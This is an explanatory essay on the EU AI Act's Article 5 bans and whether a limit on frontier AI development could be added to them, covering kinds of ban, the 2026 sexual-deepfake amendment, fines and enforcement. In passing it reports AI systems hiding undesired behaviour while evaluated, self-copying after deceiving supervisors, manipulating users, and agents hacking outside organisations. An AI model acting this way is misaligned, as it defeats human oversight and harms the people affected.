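# Prohibited-practice tiers in AI law and whether they could hold limits on frontier development

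## Where outright bans sit in risk-based AI law

Risk-based AI laws sort AI by how dangerous lawmakers consider it and set heavier duties for the more dangerous kinds. Most AI falls in the lowest tier, which carries few duties or none. The highest tier, the prohibited-practice tier, is a short list of practices that are banned outright. The best-known list is Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Among other things, it bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it, for instance in an unrelated part of life.

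Article 5's list is an obvious place to start when drafting a limit or pause on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, because it already consists of bans. A frontier limit may not fit there, though, because Article 5 covers AI products that somebody sells or uses. A limit on frontier development has to apply earlier, while a company is still training the model and there may be no product.

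Risk-based regulation is older than AI. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers responded to complaints of over-regulation by concentrating inspectors' time on the activities that could do the most damage. Food safety and banking regulators later adopted it. Fry finds no agreed definition, but describes a common routine in which regulators define, measure and rank risks, then use the ranking to decide what to ban, what to watch closely and what to leave alone.

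The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead, where nobody can calculate either one. If frontier models are among them, there is little basis for ranking their risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act as putting severity first. That would help a drafter somewhat, because one could argue from how bad an outcome would be before settling how likely it is.

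### The levels of the EU Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, counts four levels in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

The EU AI Act's top risk tier is "unacceptable risk", and Article 5 bans whatever falls in it. For example, an employer breaks this rule by using software to read staff members' emotions from their voices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

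The next tier down is high-risk AI, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Companies may sell it only if they first manage risks, check their data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The bans are already in force, but these duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act last July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

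Transparency duties cover AI that might mislead people about what they are dealing with. A chatbot has to tell users that it is not human, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to label it. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Enforcement of the bans began the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries no duties under these levels. An estimate made while the European Commission was preparing its proposal put this remainder at 85% of AI systems.

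Gasiola and colleagues count three risk levels rather than four, because some legal scholars do not regard the transparency duties as a separate level. The ban list is the same either way. A system's level depends mostly on its purpose. An employer's emotion-reading software is illegal, for example, but the same software is lawful at the same workplace if its purpose is medical or to keep people safe. The intrusion on the worker is just as great, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, but the legitimate purpose moves the software from prohibited to high-risk.

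Article 1 of the Act lists the rules for general-purpose AI models separately from the prohibitions and the high-risk requirements. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. An example is the large language model underneath a chatbot. Heavier rules apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's summary, the risks that makers of these models have to address include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. People cite much the same dangers when they call for a limit on frontier development. The Act already covers these dangers, but through duties to assess and reduce risk rather than a list of bans.

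### The legal terms a ban has to use

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a company trains a model that can find and exploit security holes in software without human help. The company adds a control panel and tools, calls the result Locksmith, and sells it to banks that want to test their own defences.

Training produced an AI model, while Locksmith, the working product, is an AI system. Under Recital 97 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems by themselves, because they need further parts, such as a user interface. The distinction matters when a company relies on it to defend itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts the case of Clearview AI, an American firm that trained facial recognition on up to three billion images. When regulators accused it of violating privacy,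 Clearview replied that its algorithm and its database of facial data were separate components, and that the algorithm was neutral. It went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper acknowledges that differences in privacy law mainly explain that outcome, so the case shows which defence to expect but does not prove that it works.

The distinction between AI systems and models matters for a limit on frontier development, because Article 5 applies to systems, while a frontier developer spends months training a model. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company or an authority can break Article 5 by marketing certain AI systems, putting them into service or using them.

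Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Locksmith's maker is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the maker also runs Locksmith on its own network, it is both. A company that trains a model but supplies it to nobody and puts no system into service is not a provider.

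Placing on the market means supplying a system or a general-purpose model in the EU for the first time, in the course of business. The European Commission counts online access and downloads as well as physical copies, so Locksmith is on the market once the first European bank can log in. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, whether to a deployer or for the provider's own use. This covers work done entirely in-house, and one of the guidelines' examples is a public authority that builds a scoring system to predict benefit fraud and starts running it. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads it broadly enough to include misuse, so the employer with the emotion-reading software breaks the ban even if the seller's contract forbade that use.

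None of these terms describes training, and the Act excludes research and development done before a product reaches the market. Article 3 has some 70 definitions, including one for "floating-point operation", the unit engineers use to measure the computation in training, but none for a training run. The European Parliament's negotiating text, archived by Digital Policy Alert, had defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful model with computing resources above a very high threshold. The term is not in the final law, and a drafter who wants to stop training would have to restore something like it.

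### Four kinds of ban

People who call for a ban on dangerous AI may mean quite different laws. Locksmith helps distinguish four possibilities that are often confused. The clauses below are imaginary.

| Kind of ban | Imaginary clause | What happens to Locksmith |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban: turns on what a system is for, or what it does to people | "No one may supply or use an AI system for entering computer networks without their owners' consent." | Banks go on buying it to test themselves. A burglar who uses it breaks the law. |
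| Capability ban: turns on what a system can do, whatever anyone uses it for | "No one may supply or use an AI system that is able to enter protected computer networks without human help." | It comes off the market, and the banks lose it too. The company may still train its successor. |
| Development ban: forbids building or training, whether or not anyone ever sells or uses the result | "No one may train an AI model that is likely to be able to enter protected computer networks without human help." | The company may not train a successor, even to keep in its own laboratory. |
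| Pause: a ban on development or release with an end written into it | "Until the regulator has approved a method of containment, no one may train an AI model that is likely to be able to enter protected computer networks without human help." | Training stops, and starts again if the regulator approves a method. |

Some of the confusion arises because these terms describe different features of a ban. "Use" and "capability" describe what triggers it, "development" describes how early it applies, and "pause" describes how long it lasts. One clause can therefore fit several terms. The pause in the table, for example, is also a development ban triggered by a capability. A use ban can also apply to people other than users. The ban on emotion recognition at work, for instance, also stops companies from selling software for that purpose.

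The kinds of ban differ in what a regulator would have to prove. For a use ban, the sales material or the buyer's conduct may be enough evidence. A capability ban requires someone to test the finished system. A development ban has to apply before there is anything to test, so the regulator must forecast what a model will be able to do or use a proxy, such as the amount of computing used to build it. This is probably the main practical reason a development ban is harder to write than it sounds.

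Article 5 consists largely of use bans. The newest one comes closest to a capability ban because it can apply to a general image generator whose maker did not intend it to produce sexual deepfakes but failed to put adequate safeguards in place. But recital 12 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities to generate images and video.

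### The claim to test, and a drafter's questions

The prohibited tier is plausibly the only place for an outright ban in risk-based AI laws. Gasiola and colleagues match each level of these laws with a strategy for managing risk: the top level avoids risks altogether, high-risk rules reduce them, and the lowest level accepts them. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) calls Article 5 the legal frontier of AI in the EU, and stresses that the legislators judged the risk themselves instead of leaving it to be decided later, case by case. If the prohibited tier is the only place for a ban, a limit on frontier development has to go into Article 5 and be written in terms of systems, markets and uses.

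The prohibited tier may be less distinct from the high-risk tier than it appears. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that fails the requirements may not lawfully go on sale either, although the seller can lift that restriction by complying. The bans in Article 5 also have exceptions, such as the one for medical and safety purposes, and a ban with exceptions can end up close to a permission with conditions. Authorities may also have powers over general-purpose models that amount to stopping one, and a legislature can always pass a separate statute outside the tiers.

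A drafter can test the claim by working through the questions below in order, since an early answer may make much of the later work unnecessary.

1. What do the existing bans forbid, to whom do they apply, and from what moment?
2. How does a new ban get onto the list? The European Commission can change the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for general-purpose models by itself, but Article 5 is not among the parts it can amend alone.
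3. Does any other country's list reach further than the EU's, so that there is a model to copy?
4. What exactly should the clause forbid: a use, a capability, an amount of training compute, or a line of research?
5. Does the legislature have the authority to forbid it? Most of Article 5 rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a model that never leaves the laboratory is an awkward object for that power.
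6. Do authorities already have some other means of stopping a frontier model, which would make a new ban unnecessary or at least less urgent?
7. Would a separate law do the job better than an extra line in a risk-based one?
8. When somebody applies the draft wording to real cases, does it catch the models it should and leave the others alone?

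## Reading an existing ban: the eight original prohibitions of Article 5

Points (a) to (h) of Article 5(1) contain the eight bans that have applied since 2 February 2025. Each is one long sentence that names a prohibited act, a kind of AI system, and a purpose or effect that makes the system unacceptable. Some add a threshold of harm, and some add exceptions. An authority has to show every part, so each extra condition makes a ban narrower.

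The table breaks down the Act's wording as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. "Supply" stands for both placing on the market and putting into service. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice.

| Ban | Forbidden act | Kind of system | Purpose or effect | Harm needed | Exceptions in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
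| (a) Manipulation | Supply or use | Deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Aims to distort people's decisions materially, or has that effect | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | Supply or use | Exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None |
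| (c) Social scoring | Supply or use | Rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics | Leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | The worse treatment is enough | None |
| (d) Crime prediction | Supply "for this specific purpose", or use | Assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime | Relies solely on profiling or personality traits | None | Support for a human assessment that already has objective, verifiable facts behind it |
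| (e) Face scraping | Supply "for this specific purpose", or use | Collects facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Creates or expands a facial recognition database | None | None |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Supply "for this specific purpose", or use | Infers people's emotions | Operates in workplaces or education | None | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | Supply "for this specific purpose", or use | Sorts individuals by their biometric data | Deduces race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | None | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, and some police work |
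| (h) Live biometric identification | Use only | Identifies people remotely and in real time, for example by their faces | Serves law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces | None | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

Only the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities require significant harm. For the others, the legislators decided in advance that the practice was harmful enough to ban. An authority that catches an employer reading emotions from workers' voices, for example, does not have to show that any worker was harmed. The drafter of a frontier limit would probably want to copy that approach, because evidence of harm from a very dangerous model might come too late to be useful.

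The words "for this specific purpose" appear in four of the bans, (d) to (g). Grammatically, they limit only the ban on putting a system into service. But in its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reads the face-scraping ban as covering only tools marketed or put into service for indiscriminate face scraping. A company may therefore sell a general web scraper that could collect faces, but a customer who uses it that way breaks the ban on use. The phrase would leave a large gap in a limit on frontier development, since a general-purpose model has no specific purpose.

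The ban on live biometric identification is unusual because it covers only use for law enforcement, so in practice it binds the police. Article 5 does not stop a company from building or selling such a system. Police may use one for the purposes in the last column if national law allows it and a judge or an independent authority has given permission. In an emergency they may start first, but they must request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. This is close to a licensing scheme, and someone drafting a pause could cite it as a precedent within Article 5 for a ban that an authority can lift case by case.

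### Working through the manipulation ban

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They do, however, apply the bans to dozens of examples. In one of them, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits individual users' weaknesses and encourages dangerous habits, such as exercising too hard without rest or water. Some users will foreseeably follow the advice, and one might have a heart attack. The ban applies in four steps:

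1. The company has placed the chatbot on the market, which is one of the forbidden acts.
2. The chatbot uses a forbidden technique, because exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses is manipulative. The word "purposefully" in the ban is misleading here, since the Commission does not require a human purpose. A system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because human feedback rewarded it.
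3. The technique materially distorts behaviour, meaning that people make decisions they would not otherwise have made. The company may have meant well, but the effect is enough. Authorities usually consider the average member of the affected group, a test borrowed from consumer law, and they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A heart attack qualifies. There also has to be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

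The company in the example also took no suitable measures to prevent the harm, and the Commission counts that against it. To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether smaller effects accumulate. Injuries and deaths count as significant, but bruises usually do not.

Small changes to the facts can take a chatbot outside the ban. If it used subliminal messages to help people stop smoking, it would not meet the ban's harm requirement, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if its provider warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. If a user becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the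 provider could not have known about, there is no causal link between the chatbot and the harm.

Another of the Commission's examples is much closer to concerns about frontier AI. An AI system learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it and stops its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and says the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

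The third step requires that a person's decision be distorted, and it is not obvious how this example meets that requirement. Presumably the person is the evaluator, who approves a system she would otherwise have rejected. The harm would then fall on others, which the text allows. That argument seems reasonable, but no authority is known to have tried it, and it would apply only once a company supplies the system or puts it to use.

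### Working through the face-scraping ban

The ban on face scraping also has four conditions. Somebody must supply or use an AI system, the aim must be to create or expand a facial recognition database, the scraping (automatic copying, usually in bulk) must be untargeted, and the images must come from the internet or CCTV.

The Commission describes a company whose software searches social media for pictures containing human faces. The software saves each picture along with its web address, its location and sometimes the person's name, then converts the face into a mathematical representation. A customer can upload a photograph to check whether it matches anyone in the database. This example meets all four conditions. The Commission does not name a company, but the description closely resembles Clearview AI's business.

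A database does not have to exist solely for facial recognition to count. It is enough that someone could use it that way. Nor does it help the company that people published the pictures themselves, or that its software respected websites' requests not to copy them. But the ban has clear limits:

- Searching for one criminal, or for a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted and therefore outside the ban.
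- Collecting voices instead of faces is outside it, and so is collecting faces without an AI system.
- A developer may gather large numbers of faces to train an image generator that produces fictitious people, because the result does not recognise real ones.

Someone could try to get around the ban by collecting one group of people after another until the database covers nearly everybody. The Commission treats this as untargeted scraping if the end result is the same. A limit on large training runs would need a similar rule, since a developer might otherwise divide one run into several smaller ones.

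Of the eight bans, the one on untargeted scraping of facial images comes closest to a ban on making something. It applies while somebody is assembling the database, even if nobody ever searches it. However, it forbids the AI tool that does the collecting, so it is still a ban on supplying or using an AI system. If a company finished a database before the ban applied and has not expanded it with AI scraping since, only data protection law governs it. A frontier limit would raise the same question of whether to cover models that already exist.

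### Running a frontier model through all eight

Suppose Locksmith's maker trains a much more capable general-purpose model. It can break into protected networks without help, give competent advice on making biological weapons, and work for days unsupervised.

None of the eight bans applies during training, which falls under the Act's exclusion for research and development. The exclusion may no longer cover the system once the company adds an interface and uses the system to write in-house software, because the company has then arguably put it into service for its own use, even though no customer has seen it. The bans still wouldn't apply, because writing software is not one of the eight practices.

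If the company sells the system to the public as a chatbot, five of the bans depend mainly on what a customer does with it. A welfare office might have it score claimants on unrelated behaviour, or a police force might have it predict crimes from personality profiles. A school might use it to infer pupils' moods from video, and an advertiser might use it to guess people's religion from their faces. If police connected it to street cameras to identify passers-by, the ban on live identification would apply. In each case the customer breaks the law, and other customers can still use the same model lawfully.

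The ban on face scraping does not cover the model either. The model's training data may include millions of photographs of people, but the company did not collect them to build a facial recognition database. The ban would apply if a customer instructed the system to search the internet and build one.

That leaves manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, the only two bans that depend mainly on the system's own behaviour. They could apply if the chatbot encouraged a lonely teenager to self-harm, or impersonated someone's relative to obtain money. They do not cover most of the dangers that lead people to call for a frontier limit. A terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen and receives it has made his own decision, so nobody has manipulated him. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network may do so without influencing anyone. The same is true of a model that copies itself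 to outside computers, unless it first deceives its supervisors. Without manipulation or exploitation, neither ban would apply, even if the harm were far worse than a heart attack.

One EU member state has already noticed part of this gap. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, but marked the issue for further monitoring. Even the proposed ban would depend on the system's intended purpose, so a general-purpose model that happened to be excellent at writing malware might not be covered.

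### What general-purpose providers have to do

The bans apply to general-purpose systems, and the European Commission expects providers not to supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that customers are reasonably likely to use directly for a prohibited practice. Providers should also build in effective and verifiable safeguards against misuse they can foresee, to the extent that the measures are feasible and proportionate. Their terms of use should rule out prohibited practices, and their instructions should explain what human oversight the system needs. Customers must not bypass the safeguards. Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt it from Article 5.

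How much a provider must do depends on the ban. A chatbot provider can test for manipulation and change the design before release. A provider of emotion recognition may be unable to tell whether a customer is an employer or whether a medical exception applies. The Commission accepts that in such cases the provider may have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions. If the provider learns, for example from a report, that a particular customer is breaking the ban, it should act. It does not have to monitor everything its customers do, and the Commission warns against general monitoring.

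The phrase "reasonably likely to behave" is useful to anyone drafting limits on frontier development because it makes a provider responsible for what its system does, even if nobody intended it. But the guidelines apply that standard only to behaviour Article 5 already prohibits. They call for safeguards against manipulation, for example, but not for withholding a model because of its capabilities.

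### The criticism that the bans are too narrow

Critics doubted that the bans would prevent much, even among the practices they addressed. The European Commission published its first draft of the Act in April 2021. A few months later, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) concluded in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the draft's prohibitions on manipulation "may have little practical impact". They thought the Commission's own examples bordered on the fantastical. In one, an employer plays an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins to keep them driving longer than is safe. In the other, a talking doll encourages a child to do dangerous things.

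Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the draft covered only systems that used manipulative techniques "in order to" distort behaviour, an intent few sellers would admit to. A seller could also offer a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. They also objected that the draft required physical or psychological harm to an individual, although harm from a manipulative product often builds up gradually, without any single serious event. They added that EU consumer law already covered much of the same conduct. Finally, they questioned why the draft banned social scoring only for public authorities, when private companies control services that people can hardly do without, such as telecommunications and transport.

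The final text meets several of these objections. Both manipulation bans now apply even when the effect is unintended, and the social scoring ban covers private companies. The list of vulnerabilities includes social and economic situations such as extreme poverty. Harm is no longer limited to physical and psychological harm, and the European Commission also counts financial losses and effects that accumulate over time. But the harm must now be "significant", a word the draft did not contain.

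The objection about general-purpose systems is only partly answered. Providers can no longer ignore foreseeable manipulation because their product has many uses. But for the bans tied to a specific purpose, the Commission may still expect little more than a clause in the terms of use.

The argument has continued since the Act became law. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the manipulation ban is likely to miss language models whose answers are accurate but misleading, partly because the ban requires intent. The claim about intent conflicts with both the text and the guidelines, because the ban can apply to a system that distorts behaviour even if that was not its objective. The paper's broader conclusion may still be right, because a misleading answer seldom causes provable, significant harm by itself. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* also describes the scope of Article 5 as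 limited.

The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, on the grounds that violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. If a frontier limit were added to the list, developers would argue for the same narrow reading, so the clause could not rely on a regulator or a court to define vague words such as "dangerous" or "advanced".

### Fines, enforcers and cases so far

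A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same ceiling for the new deepfake bans.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of turnover. Moving one of these duties into the prohibited tier under Article 5 would more than double the maximum fine for a large developer, from €600 million to €1.4 billion for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

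Each member state decides whether, and how far, its own public authorities can be fined. The ban on live biometric identification applies to the police, so in some countries breaking it might not lead to a fine. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

Enforcement mostly falls to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for EU institutions. Authorities can open a case themselves or act on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case extends beyond one country, the national authority has to inform the Commission and the authorities in other member states, and the Commission can end up deciding whether the practice is prohibited.

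The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office's enforcement powers also cover the rules on prohibited practices. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct problems or reduce risks.

As of early December 2026, no fine or formal decision under Article 5 is publicly known, although a national case may have gone largely unnoticed. The bans had applied for 18 months before the rules for enforcing them took effect in August. In May 2026 the European Commission reported that member states were still designating their authorities, and that several had cited a lack of practical experience with the bans. The absence of cases does not yet show that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were right, because authorities have had only four months to bring one.

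In the first major test of the Act's enforcement, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. There is no sign that the investigation relies on Article 5. None of the eight bans mentions breaking into computers, so the duties on general-purpose models are a more likely basis for any action.

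## Adding a ban to the list: the 2026 amendment on sexual deepfakes

None of the eight original bans would stop a frontier model, so a limit in Article 5 would have to be a new point on the list. The EU has added to the list once, in 2026, when it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The amendment took about a year from the European Commission's proposal to the day the ban applied, and its wording is closer to a capability ban than that of any earlier ban on the list.

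### Who can change the list

Article 112 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 112* page reproduces, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the bans in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III need amending. The Commission sends its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments sit. The review doesn't change the list of bans, so if the Commission concludes that one is missing, it still has to propose a law.

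Negotiators agreed on the deepfake ban two weeks before the European Commission sent its 2026 findings to the Council on 20 May, so the ban did not come out of this review. The review is nevertheless a way to submit evidence to the Commission. According to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a notice on the Portuguese government's digital portal, the findings also cover the contributions that the Commission received. One member state's suggestion to ban AI that writes malware reached the Commission through the review.

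The high-risk list is easier to change. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a legal act that it adopts alone under a power the legislators gave it in advance. For example, it could add another kind of recruitment software, because employment is already one of the areas in Annex III. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without either having to approve it.

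Article 97 of the Act lists every provision that gives the Commission this power. The list includes Article 7, on the high-risk list, and Article 51(3), on the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not Article 5. When Parliament and the Council revised Article 97 in 2026, they gave the Commission two new powers, both on technical matters, and again left out Article 5.

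The omission is probably due to the EU's treaties, which allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. An outright ban would be hard to describe as non-essential, since it restricts what companies may sell and carries the Act's highest fines. A drafter might be able to combine the two methods by adding a ban to Article 5 that refers to the computing threshold for systemic risk. Creating the ban would take a full law, but the Commission could later move the threshold by delegated act. A developer could object in court that moving the threshold had then become an essential decision.

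A new ban therefore has to go through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Only the Commission can start the process, but it doesn't control what Parliament and the Council add to its proposal. Parliament and the Council each settle their own position, and negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in meetings known as trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

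### From proposal to application

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 as a bill to simplify the Act and make it easier to implement. The European Commission (2025) explained that member states were late in appointing authorities and that technical standards for high-risk AI were not ready. The bill did not propose any new bans.

Around the turn of the year, people discovered that Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, would undress people in photographs. Users generated thousands of nude images, including some of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The international outcry took some weeks to affect the bill. On 12 February, the member state chairing the Council circulated a compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*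 (2026). Its recitals went from correcting bias to certifying products without mentioning a ban. By the end of March, both Parliament and the Council had included a ban in their positions.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its proposal, without a ban | 19 November 2025 | – |
| Parliament adopts its position, with a ban | 26 March 2026 | 4.2 |
| Negotiators agree on a common text | 6 May 2026 | 1.3 |
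| Parliament approves the text | 16 June 2026 | 1.3 |
| Parliament and Council sign the regulation | 8 July 2026 | 0.7 |
| Regulation enters into force | 27 July 2026 | 0.6 |
| Ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 4.2 |

The bill became law a little over eight months after the Commission proposed it, and the ban began to apply about twelve and a half months after the proposal. The ban itself moved faster, with only four months between Parliament's March position and entry into force. The eight original bans took nearly four years to go from the Commission's draft in April 2021 to application in February 2025.

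A limit on frontier training might not move as quickly if it were proposed by itself, because it would lack the kind of deadline this bill had. The duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so anyone who wanted to postpone them had to finish the bill before then. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) expected a deal at the negotiating session on 28 April. European Parliament and Council negotiators did not reach one that day because they disagreed about Annex I, the list of product safety laws that overlap with the Act, but they settled about a week later.

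Parliament voted on the agreed text on 16 June. According to a note by the Council of the EU, two right-wing groups had tabled 14 amendments, but Parliament adopted none. The vote was on the whole package, including the postponement, so the result is weak evidence of how members felt about the ban.

The Council's note also contains the text with Parliament's changes marked, and every line of the ban appears as an addition to the Commission's proposal. This is encouraging for a drafter, because a new ban does not have to come from the Commission. But it does need an open bill to attach to, and it should have some connection with that bill's subject. In recital 11, the legislators justify the deepfake ban partly as a clarification for companies that addresses "implementation challenges". That looks like an effort to make it fit a bill about simplification, and a limit on training would be harder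 to present that way.

### What the new points forbid

The final wording is in the Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which adds two points to Article 5(1).

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has freely and explicitly consented to that particular use. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or pictures of people who do not exist. A clothes shop may offer a virtual fitting room as long as it exposes no intimate parts, and a hospital may use AI on mammograms. Paragraph 1b also excludes edits to an existing intimate picture that make it no more revealing or explicit, such as changing the background.

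Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It makes an exception where national law recognises a defence for people who have a right to handle such material. Recital 13 gives the example of police investigating a crime. It also mentions red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, when this is done to check that the system complies with the ban. A capability ban on frontier models would need a similar exception, since evaluators cannot measure a dangerous capability without trying to bring it out.

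Both points forbid supply and use, like most of the original bans, but paragraph 1a narrows them. A provider breaks the ban if producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. A provider who never intended it can still break the ban by failing what might be called the foreseeable-output test:

- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
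- The system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency may therefore use a poorly protected image generator to make pictures of shoes, even if the generator's provider is breaking the law. The ban also does not apply to a deployer who produces a forbidden image by accident.

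### Why this is closer to a capability test

Suppose a company sells a photo editor that can change people's clothes. It advertises the editor to fashion shops, and its terms of use forbid nudity. An authority that looked only at the intended purpose would find nothing wrong.

Under the foreseeable-output test, the authority could upload photographs of consenting volunteers, enter simple requests and check the results. If the editor undressed most of the volunteers, and did so again the next day, the output would be reproducible. If the company had trained the editor on a large collection of nude photographs, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the output. The authority would then examine the safeguards, such as whether the company had trained the model to refuse such requests and whether it acted on complaints.

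An authority could do all this on the day the editor went on sale, before anyone had misused it. The original bans leave less room for such early action. To apply the ban on emotion recognition, an authority needs to know that the software is for a workplace or a school. The manipulation ban can apply because of how a system behaves, but only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The foreseeable-output test has no separate harm requirement and applies regardless of the provider's purpose.

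The Commission already expected something similar of providers in its non-binding 2025 guidelines. Article 5 now includes the standard for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

The ban covers a system only if it has the capability and also lacks adequate safeguards, so it is still not a pure capability ban. If two companies sold the same model, one with filters and one without, only the second would break the law. The imaginary capability ban on Locksmith, the hacking tool, was stricter, because vetting customers more carefully would not have made the tool legal.

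The safeguards condition also helps justify the ban legally. According to Recital 14, the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but this is justified partly because providers whose systems have some other purpose need only take reasonable and adequate measures. A ban on a capability without such a condition would need a different justification.

Under Recital 12, providers should remain free to develop their systems' technical ability to produce or alter pictures, video and sound. The ban should apply to providers only when they place a system on the market or put it into service. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text of 13 May did not yet state this second point, although the articles already had the same effect.

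The photo editor's maker could therefore discover during training that its model undresses people, and keep training it. The company might break other laws, and certainly would if its training data included child abuse material, but it would not break Article 5 until it supplied the editor without adequate safeguards. Paragraph 1a mentions training only as one reason why an output may be foreseeable.

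Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot override its articles. This matters little here because the articles do not cover development either. Someone proposing a frontier limit can cite paragraph 1a as evidence that the EU's legislators are willing to ban a system because of its capabilities. Opponents can cite recital 12 as evidence that the legislators considered whether the ban should affect development and decided that it should not.

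### How the drafts differed, and who wanted what

*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, quotes the European Parliament's draft of the ban. Comparing that draft with the final law shows what changed during the negotiations.

| | Parliament's draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Realistic images and videos of an identifiable person | The same, plus audio and similar material, and child sexual abuse material |
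| Safeguards | The ban does not apply to providers who have "effective safety measures" and maintain them after release | If the output is not the intended purpose, the ban applies only where it is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are not reasonable and adequate |
| Use | No separate condition for users | Only use for the purpose of making the material |
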